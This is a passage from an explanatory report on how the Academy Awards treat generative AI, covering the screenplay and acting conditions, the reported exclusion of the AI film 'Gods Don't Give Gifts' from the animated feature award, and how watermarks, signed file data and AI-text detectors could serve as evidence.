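| Suggested plot turn | Probably eligible | Literary material | Protects the script, but not the bare idea |
| Machine draft, rewritten | Depends on the rewriting, with no stated threshold | Literary material | Protects the writer's changes and creative arrangement |
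| Some machine dialogue | No clear answer | Literary material | Protects the script except for the machine's lines |
| Whole script from a prompt | Ineligible | Unclear, because the contract sets no minimum for the writer's share | No protection |

In one example in Article 72, a company gives a writer an unpublished, AI-generated story and asks for a television script based on it. The company must pay the writer for both a story and a script, as if the writer had created both. If the same thing happened with a film, every line of the screenplay might be human-authored even though the plot was AI-generated. The Academy's condition applies to "screenplays", which suggests that the script would be eligible. It is less clear whether it would compete as an original or an adapted screenplay. The Guild would not count the story as source material, but the Writers Branch Executive Committee decides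 the category itself.

### Whether "human-authored" is too vague to apply

Critics can fairly object that writers don't know in advance what the condition allows. Two news organizations read it in nearly opposite ways, and the committee's decisions are final. The uncertainty may also encourage writers to hide their use of AI. Admitting to having rewritten a machine's draft invites a review that a writer who keeps quiet may never face, especially since AI-detection software can be wrong.

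This objection is weak in clear cases. A committee can accept the use of a spelling checker, or reject a script that AI generated from one paragraph, without a definition. The objection is much stronger for rewritten drafts and partly machine-written dialogue, where two careful committees could reach different decisions on the same facts.

The Academy could set a percentage, as it does for music. The 98th rulebook requires an original score to make up at least 35% of the music in a film. In a sequel or franchise film, no more than 20% of the score may reuse themes and music from earlier scores. These limits are workable because composers submit a cue sheet, a list of every piece of music in the film. A composer whose score falls below 35% can still ask the music branch's committee in writing to accept it.

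A percentage limit on AI-written text would work badly for screenplays. If the Academy counted words, a writer could reword every line of a machine's draft and claim to have written all of it, even though the plot, the characters and the meaning of each speech were unchanged. Another writer could exceed the limit by using a chatbot for a long list of radio messages that hardly affects the film. A word count would also require a reliable record of who wrote what.

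Fellow writers are better placed to judge these differences, and the Guild already relies on them to settle disputes about credit. Under its *Screen Credits Manual*, three experienced members read the drafts and assess each writer's contribution to the dramatic construction, scenes, characters and dialogue. A later writer generally needs to have contributed more than a third of the screenplay to earn a credit, or half if it began as another writer's original. The readers measure these shares by how much each person's work matters to the finished script, not by counting lines.

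That process depends on having the drafts. The Academy's committee normally receives only the shooting script, and even an excellent writer may be unable to tell from it how the text was written. Committee members can make the same kind of judgment only if the Academy uses its new right to request more information and the writer has kept material to send.

Judgment by peers can also leave filmmakers without an explanation. In November 2026 the Academy excluded the score of Tony Gilroy's *Behemoth!*, written by nine composers, according to Inquisitr's *Tony Gilroy calls Academy ruling on his 9-composer score 'a frightened decision'* (2026). The filmmakers found out days before preliminary voting was due to begin. An Academy representative did not say which provision the score had failed to meet, and said that decisions are final. Gilroy called the decision "territorial" and "fear-based".

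The exclusion may have been correct, and it did not involve AI. The 98th rulebook bars a score "assembled from the music of more than one composer", with exceptions for equal collaborators and recognized bands. But the filmmakers still had to guess at the reason, even though the music rules are far more detailed than the single phrase that governs AI in screenplays. Writers could expect even less guidance from an unexplained ruling on "human-authored". They might also suspect the committee of protecting its own profession, since its members have an obvious interest in how much screenwriting AI is allowed to do.

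Having fellow writers judge eligibility is still the better method, but the Academy could make their decisions more predictable by publishing examples. Article 72 includes two examples of how its terms apply to a particular script and a particular payment. The Writers Branch could publish examples covering a rewritten AI draft and a script with some AI-generated dialogue, and briefly give its reasons whenever it finds a screenplay ineligible.

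## AI in the other categories and the animated film excluded in November 2026

The conditions on acting and writing do not apply to eighteen awards, including Best Picture, editing, sound and visual effects. In those categories, members still vote under the April 2025 paragraph, under which AI tools neither help nor harm a film's chances and members consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. A film must also meet each award's definition. In November 2026 the Academy reportedly excluded the AI-generated *Gods Don't Give Gifts* from the animated feature award because it did not count as animation.

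### What human authorship means in each craft

The paragraph is the same for every craft, but authorship differs between editing and music. An editor's work is largely choosing which take to use, where to cut and how long to hold a shot. An editor who uses software to find every take of a line still makes those choices. If software assembles the whole scene and the editor only approves it, a voter could reasonably think less of the editing, even if the scene works well.

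A composer might have software generate fifty melodies and then pick the best one for the score. Choosing among versions is close to what an editor does every day, but it is quite different from composing, so a voter could object to this use of AI in a score and accept a similar use in film editing.

In sound, removing traffic noise from a line of dialogue is a technical repair, but generating the sound of an entire battle from a written description replaces the designer's decisions about what the audience hears. If a production designer uses an image generator for early ideas and then draws plans for a set that carpenters build, the human share of the design is large. It is much smaller if the generated pictures go straight into the film as backgrounds.

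Visual effects are harder to judge because effects artists already depend on software that produces movement. In a simulation, an artist sets the conditions, a program calculates how water or smoke behaves, and the artist adjusts the result. A video generator also turns instructions into moving images, but it usually gives the artist less control over the details. The paragraph allows voters to see video generators as either the next step in computer effects or a replacement for the artist.

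Members can weigh human authorship only if they know how the work was made. Visual effects voters will have some help, since all members must now watch a three-minute before-and-after reel, according to Cartoon Brew. A reel can show that the city behind an actor was once a blank screen, but it may not show whether an artist designed the city or accepted the first one the software produced.

Every craft award also needs a human nominee. Under the Academy's 98th rulebook, Oscars go to "designated individuals" unless a category's special rules provide otherwise, so a soundtrack that nobody designed would have no one to receive the award. This requirement doesn't determine how much of the work the nominee must have done.

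Members vote in secret and give no reasons, so nobody could tell whether a member who ignored AI completely, or one who rejected every film that used it, had followed the paragraph.

### How widely filmmakers already use AI

Cheng (2026) reported in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* that studios increasingly use AI for special effects and for work before and after filming. Much of this work never appears on screen. Newsday (2026) cited a report by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI speeds up routine jobs such as listing props and shots. AI can also add effects to a finished film.

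Netflix's Argentine science fiction series *The Eternaut* (2025) includes an AI-generated sequence of a collapsing building. Co-chief executive Ted Sarandos called it the company's first use of the technology in a production. Newsday reported that Netflix used it because a conventional version would have cost too much for the show. A series can't compete for an Oscar, but a feature film could enter the same kind of shot for visual effects.

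*The Brutalist* received ten nominations and won three Oscars, Hannan notes, although its makers had used AI software to correct the actors' Hungarian. This was before the 2025 guidance.

The known cases are probably a small share of the total, because filmmakers have had no general duty to disclose their use of AI. The public learned about *The Brutalist* because its editor mentioned the software in an interview with a trade publication. Still, these examples show why a rule requiring films to be free of AI would have been impractical. The Academy would have had to ask how each production drew up its shot list, and it would have excluded films over tasks that no award honors.

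### Whether a film with a synthetic lead could win Best Picture

A film whose main character is a synthetic performer could still compete for Best Picture, because the acting condition disqualifies only the role. Animated films such as *Up* and *Toy Story 3* have been nominated with no actors on screen, so the award has never depended on eligible performances in the usual sense. The Academy's *Special Rules for the Best Picture of the Year Award* (2025), written for the 98th awards, first required a qualifying run in one of six American metropolitan areas.

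The lead would still matter to voters. A courtroom drama might show a synthetic defendant for 80 of its 110 minutes, though people wrote and directed the film, built the sets and played everyone else. Two voters could apply the paragraph properly and still disagree about this film. One could decide that humans were at the heart of it because they made nearly all the creative decisions. The other could answer that a courtroom drama depends on whether the audience believes the defendant, and that nobody gave that performance.

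A nomination is unlikely because all voting members can nominate for Best Picture, and actors form the largest branch. A producer deciding whether to enter such a film should treat this as a prediction about votes, not as a rule.

### How Zack London's team made *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, in which generative AI produced every image, is a better test of the general paragraph's limits than any hypothetical film. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* described its opening on December 4, 2026 as the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature.

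The director, Zack London, became known for the AI-generated science fiction shorts he publishes online as Gossip Goblin. The feature is an anthology set on a declining future Earth, in a society that has embraced transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond the limits of the human body. In one episode, a man and a mollusk fight to the death in a virtual world. Fable Studio, an AI company, produced the film and has also worked on an AI restoration of Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons*.

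London rejected the idea that "I clicked a button and out came a movie," saying that people supplied everything except the images. His account appears in Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), which draws on interviews by CBS News and The Hollywood Reporter. He said about 31 people worked on the film, working 60-hour weeks for a year. Human actors performed all the voices, and people made the music.

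*Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (Cartoon Contender, 2026) reports that the script was also written by a human and that the credits include visual leads, designers and animation leads. Accounts of the musician Grimes's part differ slightly. Inquisitr mentions a brief physical appearance, but *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that she recorded the voice of an aristocrat and that AI supplied the face and movement. The second account fits better with a film in which every image is AI-generated.

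### The submission and the reported ruling

Fable planned an Oscar campaign from the start of the release. Cartoon Contender, citing Variety, reported in October that the company would submit the film for the animated feature award, buy billboard advertising and hold advance screenings for Academy members. The category's rules required Fable to provide information supporting its claim that the film was animated.

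On November 23, the Academy published its list of eligible animated features. The list had a record 38 titles (Lang, 2026, *Oscars 2027*), but *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was not among them. The film's December opening probably doesn't explain its absence, because the previous year's list of 35 included films that still had to complete their qualifying release (Academy, 2025, *Animated, Documentary and International Feature Films Eligible for 98th Oscars Announced*).

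The list gives no reasons for leaving anything out. The explanation comes from press reports. Inquisitr wrote that the Academy ruled the film ineligible under rules that define animation as a human craft, but the Academy's own reasoning may be narrower or more detailed.

El Khyat reported on November 26 that the producer intended to appeal. A day later, Qué!'s *La primera película hecha con IA generativa se queda sin Oscar* (2026) reported that Fable was already preparing the appeal. No outcome had been reported by December 5. Under the 98th rulebook, the Academy's eligibility decisions are final.

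Some headlines made the decision sound broader than it was. *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar* (Martins, 2026) says in its headline that the film would not take part in the Oscars and that Hollywood was closing its doors to cinema without human participation. But the reported ruling concerns only one award, and the film had a crew of about 31.

### The definition of animation

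The rules for the 99th Oscars, as Cartoon Contender quotes them, say that an animated film gives characters or objects "the illusion of life" through movement created "by any human means". The category's rules don't mention AI, so the reported ruling depends on that last phrase.

For many years the Academy defined animation by technique. During the awards season for *Avatar* (2009), the rules required filmmakers to create movement and performances with a frame-by-frame technique, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The line blurs between animated and live-action films*. The Academy's *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) kept that wording for the 97th awards. They listed accepted techniques, including hand-drawn animation, computer animation, clay figures and drawing on the film itself. Motion capture and real-time puppetry were "not by themselves animation techniques".

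The Academy therefore adopted the present definition between the 97th rules of April 2024 and the 99th rules of May 2026. The change had probably begun by April 2025, since the 98th rulebook already described animation as a craft that produces a performance from inanimate objects. The first paragraph on generative AI dates from the same month. The Academy may have chosen the word "human" to keep AI out, but it may also have simply wanted a definition that covered more techniques.

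The older definition might have helped Fable, because it accepted computer animation and did not expressly require a person to create the movement. But many video generators produce all the frames of a short clip together, so a committee could have found that the process was not frame-by-frame.

The current phrase, "any human means", could cover every tool that people use to create movement, including a video generator as well as a pencil. It could also require that people, not the tool, create the movement. The second reading is more natural because people operate every tool in filmmaking, so the word "human" would exclude nothing under the first.

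Even so, that reading can't require people to make every movement by hand. In computer animation, an animator typically sets a character's main poses and the software calculates the frames between them. Simulations move the hair and clothes. The animator still decides what the character does and when, and can shorten a blink by two frames. Someone who asks a video generator for an angry woman turning away has decided that she turns, but the system determines how. If the turn looks wrong, the user can change the instructions and try again.

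Fable's case would be stronger if its animation leads had controlled the movement more closely than this, for example by supplying a sequence of drawn poses that the software had to follow or acting out gestures for it to copy. A list of job titles does not show that they did. Dated drawings or recordings that matched the finished shots would be much better evidence.

### The argument for admitting the film

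London describes generative AI as "a new form of CGI" that makes it possible to film things that would otherwise be too expensive. CGI was once a departure from drawing by hand, and the Academy now gives its animation award to computer-animated films nearly every year. Fable can argue that the definition of animation expanded to include CGI and should now expand to include generative AI.

The producers can also point to the amount of human work. Producer Edward Saatchi tells cinemas that the film is "human-made", with a human story and a human team. A director chose the shots, actors voiced the characters, and a crew spent a year rejecting and refining images. Viewers can hold these people responsible for the result, which is one fair sign of authorship.

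Fable's best legal argument comes from the general paragraph, under which AI tools are supposed to neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination. Here, the choice of tool apparently eliminated those chances. The Academy had an obvious opportunity to exclude generated images in May 2026, when it wrote express conditions for acting and writing, but it wrote none for animation. A filmmaker who read the rules that month could reasonably have concluded that an AI-animated film could enter and that voters would decide how much the human contribution was worth.

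Another argument against the exclusion is that AI could let a small team without a major studio's budget make a feature full of invented creatures and cities. Excluding films made this way favors companies that can pay hundreds of animators, whatever the quality of their ideas.

### The argument for excluding it

The animated feature award is for animation, so only human contributions to the movement count. London's script, the actors' voices and the music are real achievements, but a radio play could have all three, and they don't turn generated footage into animation. The year of 60-hour weeks doesn't either, because the definition concerns how people created movement.

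Timing and gesture are the animator's equivalent of acting. An animator decides whether a character hesitates before opening a letter, and for how long. If a generator produces the hesitation from patterns in its training material, the filmmakers may recognize it as good and keep it, but they have not animated it. The US Copyright Office reasoned similarly about text when it concluded that a person who keeps refining prompts is still choosing among the system's expressions.

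The general paragraph doesn't override the category's definition, because it covers how members treat tools when they judge an achievement, while the category's own rules determine what the achievement is. Using a camera, for example, neither helps nor harms a film's chances, but a film shot entirely in live action still can't win the animation award. The category's rules don't mention AI, but this helps Fable less than it first appears, since a branch that already required "human means" had less need of a separate AI condition than the writers and actors did.

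The Latvian film *Flow* is a good counterexample to the access argument. A small team made it on a modest budget with free animation software, and it won Best Animated Feature at the 97th Oscars.

Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter that the team presents the film to cinemas as animation because that feels more natural and makes exhibitors comfortable. "So we're calling it animation," he said. He was talking about marketing, and a film can be animation even if its producer finds the label convenient, but the remark gives a committee skeptical of the appeal a reason to question whether the film is animation.

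The wording better supports exclusion, but the argument about notice is still serious. A month before the list appeared, Cartoon Contender called the definition "too vague" and could not tell whether the branch would accept the film. If a specialist in animation awards could not predict the answer, the Academy should not expect filmmakers to.

### *Apollo 10½* and earlier disputes

Almost every earlier dispute in this category was about live action. The Academy disqualified *Arthur and the Invisibles*, *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs*, which all mix live action and animation, because they did not have animation of the primary subjects in at least 75% of the running time, excluding the credits. Robert Zemeckis's motion-capture films met resistance because the characters' movements came too directly from actors.

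Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½: A Space Age Childhood* (2022) is the most useful precedent because its makers successfully appealed its rejection. The film used rotoscoping, in which artists trace over live-action footage. The Academy first rejected it because of its "extensive use" of such footage, according to Cartoon Brew's *Filmmakers React As Academy Claims ‘Apollo 10 1/2’ Isn’t An Animated Film*. Linklater and Netflix appealed in a letter that No Film School published. They argued that rotoscoping accounted for less than 20% of the film, and producer Tommy Pallotta said it supplied only the characters' outlines.

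The Academy reversed its decision and listed the film in *95th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*. It was not nominated, but Pallotta was satisfied that the Academy had accepted it as animation.

This is somewhat encouraging for Fable because it shows that the Academy will reconsider a ruling about what animation is, but the comparison is otherwise not very favorable. Linklater's side won by showing that artists had done more of the work than the committee had assumed. Fable openly says that AI generated every image, so better information about the production may not be enough. Unless Fable can prove close human control of the movement, it needs the Academy to accept a different meaning of "human means".

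The approval of *Coyote vs. Acme* helps even less. *Academy Clears Coyote vs. Acme For Best Animated Feature Consideration* (Spake, 2026) reported in October that the film, which combines live action with animation, could enter, and it is on the Academy's list of 38. A hybrid can qualify because part of it need not be animation, but that allowance can't help a film whose every shot has the same disputed origin.

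### *Elemental* and films that use some AI

Pixar's *Elemental* (2023), which was nominated for the animated feature award, shows that machine learning alone doesn't disqualify a film. Its makers used neural style transfer, which applies the visual style of one image to another, to change the look of the flames on the fire characters. Animators still controlled what those characters did. Cartoon Contender notes that the technique was not generative AI in the sense of producing scenes from instructions, so the film is a precedent for using AI to assist animators but not to replace them.

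Most future cases will lie between *Elemental* and *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The table applies the current definition, interpreted as requiring people to create the movement, to five levels of AI use. Only the first and last levels correspond to known cases.

| Use of AI | Source of the characters' movement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the look of characters, as in *Elemental* | Animators | Eligible |
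| Generating backgrounds behind hand-animated characters | Animators | Probably eligible |
| Filling in frames between an animator's main poses | Mostly the animator | Probably eligible, if the animator controls the timing |
| Generating some complete shots | Software in those shots | Unclear, and may depend on the 75% test |
| Generating every shot | Software | Ineligible, if the reported ruling stands |

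The 75% test could set a workable limit for films that mix the two methods. If the Academy treated generated shots like live action, an 80-minute film would need at least 60 minutes in which people had animated the main characters. Generated scenery would not matter, because the test concerns the primary subjects. The Academy has not said it will count this way, and a committee that regards generated movement as worse than live action could exclude a film with much less than 20 minutes of it.

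A published limit would spare the branch from arguing about every new tool, but it would be harder to apply than the live-action test. Viewers can see roughly where live action begins and ends, but the branch would need production records to tell reliably whether an animator or a generator moved a character's hand.

### Where *Gods Don't Give Gifts* can still compete

The exclusion from the animated feature award doesn't by itself exclude the film from any other category. The definition of animation is part of only the animation rules, and for the 98th awards, films submitted as animated features could also qualify in other categories, including Best Picture, according to Animation Magazine. For the film to compete in other categories, Fable must have entered it in the general categories by the November 12 deadline. The film must also complete its Los Angeles qualifying run from December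 4 to December 10, which is exactly the required seven days if the opening day counts.

The film's best prospects are the awards for work that people did without the image generator. The screenplay should be eligible if London wrote it, as the reports suggest, and has the required credit. The music and sound can compete on the same terms as in any other film, subject to the rules for those crafts. The voice actors, including Grimes, could argue that they performed their roles, but a committee might disagree if it expects a human performance on screen as well as on the soundtrack.

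The film is a poor fit for the cinematography and visual effects awards. Nobody photographed it, so a cinematography entry is hard to justify. Visual effects artists normally demonstrate their work by showing a shot before and after they changed it, but a fully generated shot may have no earlier version.

Timing is another obstacle for Best Picture, which requires a wider American release soon after the qualifying run. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is not due to open widely until January 22, 2027, seven weeks after its first screening. The Academy usually publishes its list of films eligible for the general categories in January, and that list should show whether Fable entered the film and whether the Academy accepted it.

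## Submitting a film and showing that people made it

To enter a film for the Oscars, its distributor or production company shows it in a cinema and submits a signed form with the credits. In most categories, nobody has to send evidence about AI unless the Academy asks. The 98th rulebook, which covered films from 2025, describes the procedure in detail. When the Academy announced the 99th rules, it listed no changes to the cinema run, the form or the treatment of credits.

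### The cinema run

Under the rules for the 98th Academy Awards, a feature had to be longer than 40 minutes and play to paying audiences for seven consecutive days in the same commercial cinema. The cinema had to hold at least three screenings a day, one of them starting between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. It also had to be in Los Angeles County, New York City, the San Francisco Bay Area, or the Chicago, Dallas-Fort Worth or Atlanta area.

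A film that first reached the public online or on television was ineligible for every award. This could exclude AI filmmakers who build an audience by posting their work online. The rules did allow up to 15% of the running time to appear outside cinemas before the theatrical run, so the director of a 90-minute anthology could have posted at most 13.5 minutes of it.

Eligibility depended on the version shown during a film's qualifying run, and each film could have only one such run. If a studio changed the film later, the Academy could declare the altered version ineligible. For example, if viewers objected to an AI-generated voice after the run had ended, the studio could not safely hire an actor to re-record the part and enter the new performance.

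### The form and the credits

Only a confirmed representative of the releasing or production company could submit the online entry form. It had to include the complete screen credits, the name of the cinema, and the dates and times of the run. Everyone with a "producer" or "produced by" credit had to sign it. The stated purpose of the signatures was to make sure these people knew the criteria, the deadlines and who would receive any award, so signing did not certify that humans had made the film.

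Best Picture required its own entry, listing producers in the order of their legal billing or another contractual order, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025). Films competing for that award also need a separate form on the Academy's representation and inclusion standards.

The Academy starts with the credits on the version shown in cinemas, or as the production companies certify them, to determine who is eligible. It also copies details from the form onto the lists of eligible films that members receive, so a mistake on the form could show voters a wrong credit.

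However, the form is a poor check on AI use, because an accurate copy of the credits can still credit a person with writing a script that a chatbot wrote.

### The 2026 deadlines

The Academy's May 2026 press release gave these submission deadlines for the 99th awards:

| Entry | First deadline | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General categories, animated feature, Best Picture and the inclusion form | September 17 | November 12 |
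| Documentary feature | August 13 | October 15 |
| Animated, documentary and live-action shorts | August 13 | October 8 |
| International feature | None | September 30 |
| Original song | None | October 14 |
| Original score | None | November 4 |

In the previous year, films whose run began between January and June had to meet the September deadline for general entries, and later releases had to meet the November deadline. A film that would qualify only after the November deadline could still enter if the cinema confirmed in writing that the run would meet the requirements. The same arrangement would let a December 2026 release compete, but only if its makers had already entered it.

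The 98th rules also set December 1, 2025 as the last day to withdraw a film, with a warning that withdrawing "may risk future awards disqualification". If the Academy has kept that warning, a producer who withdraws a film after receiving a difficult question about AI may face consequences.

### The reported "Affidavit of Human Origin"

According to The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars*, producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin" when they submit a film. In this sworn written statement, they would certify, under threat of disqualification, that humans gave the credited performances and wrote the credited screenplays. The article calls the affidavit "the enforcement mechanism" for the new rules.

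The article cites no Academy document for this claim, and the Academy's publications do not support it. The May press release describes the AI changes without mentioning an affidavit. *Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award*, for the 99th Academy Awards, lists everything an entrant must send, including the online forms, the full cast and credits, and proof of the cinema release, but does not include a declaration about AI.

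The claim is therefore unsupported. A declaration could conceivably appear on the online form for general entries, but it would be odd for the Academy to announce its right to ask questions without mentioning a compulsory sworn statement. The Next Web may have misunderstood the ordinary requirement that producers sign the form.

A real affidavit would make lies easier to punish, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes. A producer may not know that a writer used a chatbot, and one who does know would still have to guess what "human-authored" means before signing.

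### When the Academy may ask about AI

The 99th version of Rule Two allows the Academy to request more information about a film's use of generative AI "if questions arise", according to the text quoted in disassociated's *Only films with human actors, writers, will be eligible for Oscar nomination*. The Academy does not have to suspect a breach. The quoted text also doesn't restrict who may raise the question, so a request could follow a newspaper interview, a crew member's complaint or a committee member's own doubts. It sets no deadline for replying and no penalty for refusing. But refusing would be risky, especially for an acting entry, if the Academy can still exclude any submission, as it could under the 98th rules.

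In 2025, the Academy considered requiring filmmakers to disclose their use of AI but decided against it, according to New York Times reporting cited in PetaPixel's *Movies That Use Generative AI Tools Can Still Win an Oscar* (2025). The Academy therefore depends largely on other people noticing when a film uses AI. Producers also have a reason not to mention it. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) notes a widespread belief that the news about AI in *The Brutalist* kept the film from winning Best Picture, and adds that Hollywood has said little about its use of AI since.

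Two categories require more information at submission. Makers of an animated feature must explain how it qualifies as animation. The Academy can exclude an international feature if the national selection committee doesn't disclose accurate information about its credits and production details. That provision doesn't mention AI, but a false account of who wrote the script would probably breach it.

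Entrants may have little time to answer a request. The Academy set the deadline for original scores at November 4, and the music branch was due to begin preliminary voting on December 7, less than five weeks later. A filmmaker who starts looking for old drafts or footage only after a request arrives may not find them in time.

### Records that could answer a request

The Academy has not published a list of acceptable evidence. The most useful records of how a film was made are the ones the production creates while making it.

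Dated drafts are the best evidence that a person wrote a screenplay. If Maya Lind, the invented writer of *Low Water*, kept forty versions from eight months of work, a committee could see where she added, moved and cut scenes, and whether a complete 110-page draft appeared in a single afternoon. But drafts don't prove where each sentence came from, because a writer can retype a chatbot's text by hand. Anyone can change a file's date by resetting the computer's clock. Copies that Maya emailed to her producer at the time are more reliable because other people hold them too.

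Writers' contracts show whom a company hired, when, and for what work. A Writers Guild production may also have letters containing the AI disclosures and consents that the Guild's contract requires, and these could answer the Academy's question directly. But a contract alone proves only what the parties agreed to, and a writer may have broken a promise not to use a chatbot.

For an acting role, a production should keep its raw footage. Complete takes, with the original sound and other actors in the frame, show that a person played the scene. The committee would have to compare them with the finished film, because a studio can record a real performance and then replace most of it. Software can also fake a take, but it would be much harder to fake days of footage from several cameras that matched the sound recordings and the daily production reports.

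A committee could compare performance-capture data with the finished character to check whether a limp or a raised eyebrow came from the actor or from an animator. The data doesn't identify the actor, so the production should also keep video of the session. Neither record proves that the actor consented, so the Academy would also need a signed agreement that covers this role.

An effects breakdown shows the stages of a finished shot, such as the original photography, the digital models and the final combined image. It can show which parts artists built and which parts software generated. The effects company normally chooses the shots, though, so breakdowns of twelve handmade shots are weak evidence of how three hundred others were made. The committee would learn more by picking the shots itself.

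### Signed file data and watermarks

Some cameras and editing programs can attach signed data, often called content credentials, to the files they produce. The data records what the device or program did, such as capturing an image or generating it with AI, and a cryptographic signature reveals any later change to that record. A valid signature is good evidence of which device or program signed the file, but not that the scene took place. For example, someone can use such a camera to film a screen showing AI-generated video, and the recording will have a valid signature.

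Missing data proves little, because many programs and websites remove it. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real* (2025), Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A film passes through many programs between the camera and the cinema, so its makers should keep the original signed files.

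A watermark is a pattern of small changes that the generator makes to the picture, sound or text itself. People don't notice the pattern, but matching software can detect it. The Next Web suggests that watermarks could eventually let the Academy verify what producers tell it. They would help only with films where the company behind the generator had used a watermark and the Academy had the software to read it.

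Watermarks can also be removed, and a producer who wanted to hide AI use would have a reason to try. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several kinds of image watermark without knowing how each one worked. After the attack, even the most resistant type was detectable in only 43% of images. The experiment used still images, so the figure may not apply to video.

Even an intact watermark would not show whether a role is eligible, because the same mark could appear on an actor's face that software had made younger or on a face it had invented. The committee would still have to find out how much of the performance came from an actor.

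### AI-text detectors and the problem of false alarms

A committee with doubts about a script might run it through an AI-text detector, which estimates from the wording whether a person or a language model wrote it. The Academy has not announced that it will use one.

Suppose it did, and that 20 of 400 submitted scripts were machine-written. The detector would catch 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag 19 (5%) of the 380 human-written scripts.

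| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Human-written | 19 | 361 | 380 |
| Total | 37 | 363 | 400 |

The detector has caught 90% of the machine-written scripts and cleared 95% of the human-written ones, but 19 of the 37 scripts it flagged were written by humans. If the Academy excluded every flagged script, it would punish more innocent writers than guilty ones. There are so many more human-written scripts that wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more flags than catching 90% of the machine-written ones.

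When cheating is rarer, a larger share of accusations are wrong. If only 4 of the 400 scripts were machine-written and the detector caught all of them, it would also flag about 20 human scripts, so roughly five out of six accusations would be wrong. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% helps a great deal. The detector in the original example would then flag about two human scripts along with the 18 machine-written ones.

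The best detectors may already do better than 5%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on human and AI-generated passages of many lengths and genres. The commercial detectors did better, and the best of them, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. It remained accurate on AI text that software had rewritten to seem human.

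People who often use AI for writing can also be very good at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one of 300 nonfiction articles.

These results are encouraging, but neither study tested feature screenplays, which consist largely of short speeches and brief descriptions. Text from newer language models may also be harder to detect. The more serious problem is that both studies classified text as either human or AI-generated, while the difficult Oscar cases involve scripts that mix the two. A detector might correctly find traces of AI in a draft that Maya spent six months rewriting, and the committee would still have to decide whether she was its author.

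A flag could therefore justify requesting drafts, but not excluding a script. In the original example, 19 innocent writers would then have to produce their records, and some might not have kept any. A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and two programs trained on similar text may well misclassify the same unusual writer.

### Who decides, and whether filmmakers can appeal

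Academy staff may do some checking before an executive committee rules on eligibility. For international features, administrators review the documents first, according to the Academy's *International Feature Film FAQs*.

The public may learn very little about the outcome. For example, the Academy's list of eligible animated features doesn't show whether a film is missing because the committee rejected it, its makers withdrew it or nobody entered it.

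The 98th rulebook included the rule "No appeals are permitted." The same paragraph allowed the Awards Committee of the Academy's board to make decisions that keep the categories consistent. The committee might use this power if the actors' and writers' committees took very different views of similar AI use, but the rulebook gave filmmakers no right to ask for such a review.

The Academy appears to have kept this policy for the 99th awards. When it excluded the score of *Behemoth!*, its representative said that all decisions are final under the rules, Inquisitr reported. The producer of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* still intends to appeal, according to El Khyat. The Academy did reverse its rejection of *Apollo 10½* in 2022 after the filmmakers objected, so a committee may sometimes reconsider. Filmmakers can ask it to, but it would be risky to plan an awards campaign around a reversal.

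### What happened to the *Behemoth!* score

The ruling on Tony Gilroy's *Behemoth!* shows how final decisions work in practice. No report has linked the ruling to AI. Gilroy contrasted the film with AI, calling it "handmade" and citing its nine composers and 300 human musicians.

In September 2026 he sent the Academy an application, which he said its administration had encouraged, and a letter that all nine composers had endorsed. The letter explained that they had equal pay and contracts, alphabetical billing, and a rule that the whole group must approve every important decision. The Academy said its awards office routinely passes such material to the music branch's executive committee, which decides. The Academy does not publish the committee members' names.

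The Academy didn't explain the rejection. IndieWire and Gold Derby reported that the committee had applied the ban on scores assembled from several composers' music, and The A.V. Club's *Tony Gilroy's Behemoth! not allowed to compete for Best Original Score* attributed the same explanation to Variety.

If those reports are right, Gilroy's evidence may have been truthful and still not have helped him. He had told the composers not to communicate while they wrote, because he wanted nine distinct voices, and they began to collaborate only when the production was ready for its final mix. Equal pay and billing show that he treated them as a group, but not that they composed the music together. A filmmaker who used AI could face the same problem, since detailed records of how a machine drafted a script may prove that the script is ineligible.

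The exclusion affected only the score. Lukas Frank's "Your God Is Sleeping", a song from the film, can still compete. Shortlists are due on December 15.

Gilroy accepted that standards have some value but argued that the Academy should have let the voters decide. "But why keep it in a star chamber?" he asked. His proposal would work badly for AI, because thousands of voters can't each examine a writer's drafts or an actor's raw footage. A small committee can, and it could also protect confidential material.

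His complaint about secrecy is stronger. If the committee rejects a screenplay without explaining why, the writer can't know whether to keep better records next time or change how she works. The screenplay may have failed because she lost her early drafts, or because the committee thinks a chatbot wrote too much of it.

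## How other awards treat AI-generated work

Other awards have excluded any work made with AI, required a minimum human contribution, made entrants disclose their use of AI, or left the matter to voters. Some combine these approaches. The Academy's rules require a minimum human contribution for acting and writing and otherwise rely mainly on voters.

### Rules from before and after May 2026

The Academy was not the first awards body to require human work. The Recording Academy, which gives the Grammy Awards, announced in June 2023 that "only human creators" could win, according to TheGrio's *Grammys* (2023). SAG-AFTRA (2025) marked a rule on AI performances as new that year in the entry instructions for its Actor Awards. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) restricted AI in its Nebula Awards in December 2025, and the Television Academy added a statement on AI to its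 Emmy rules in January 2026.

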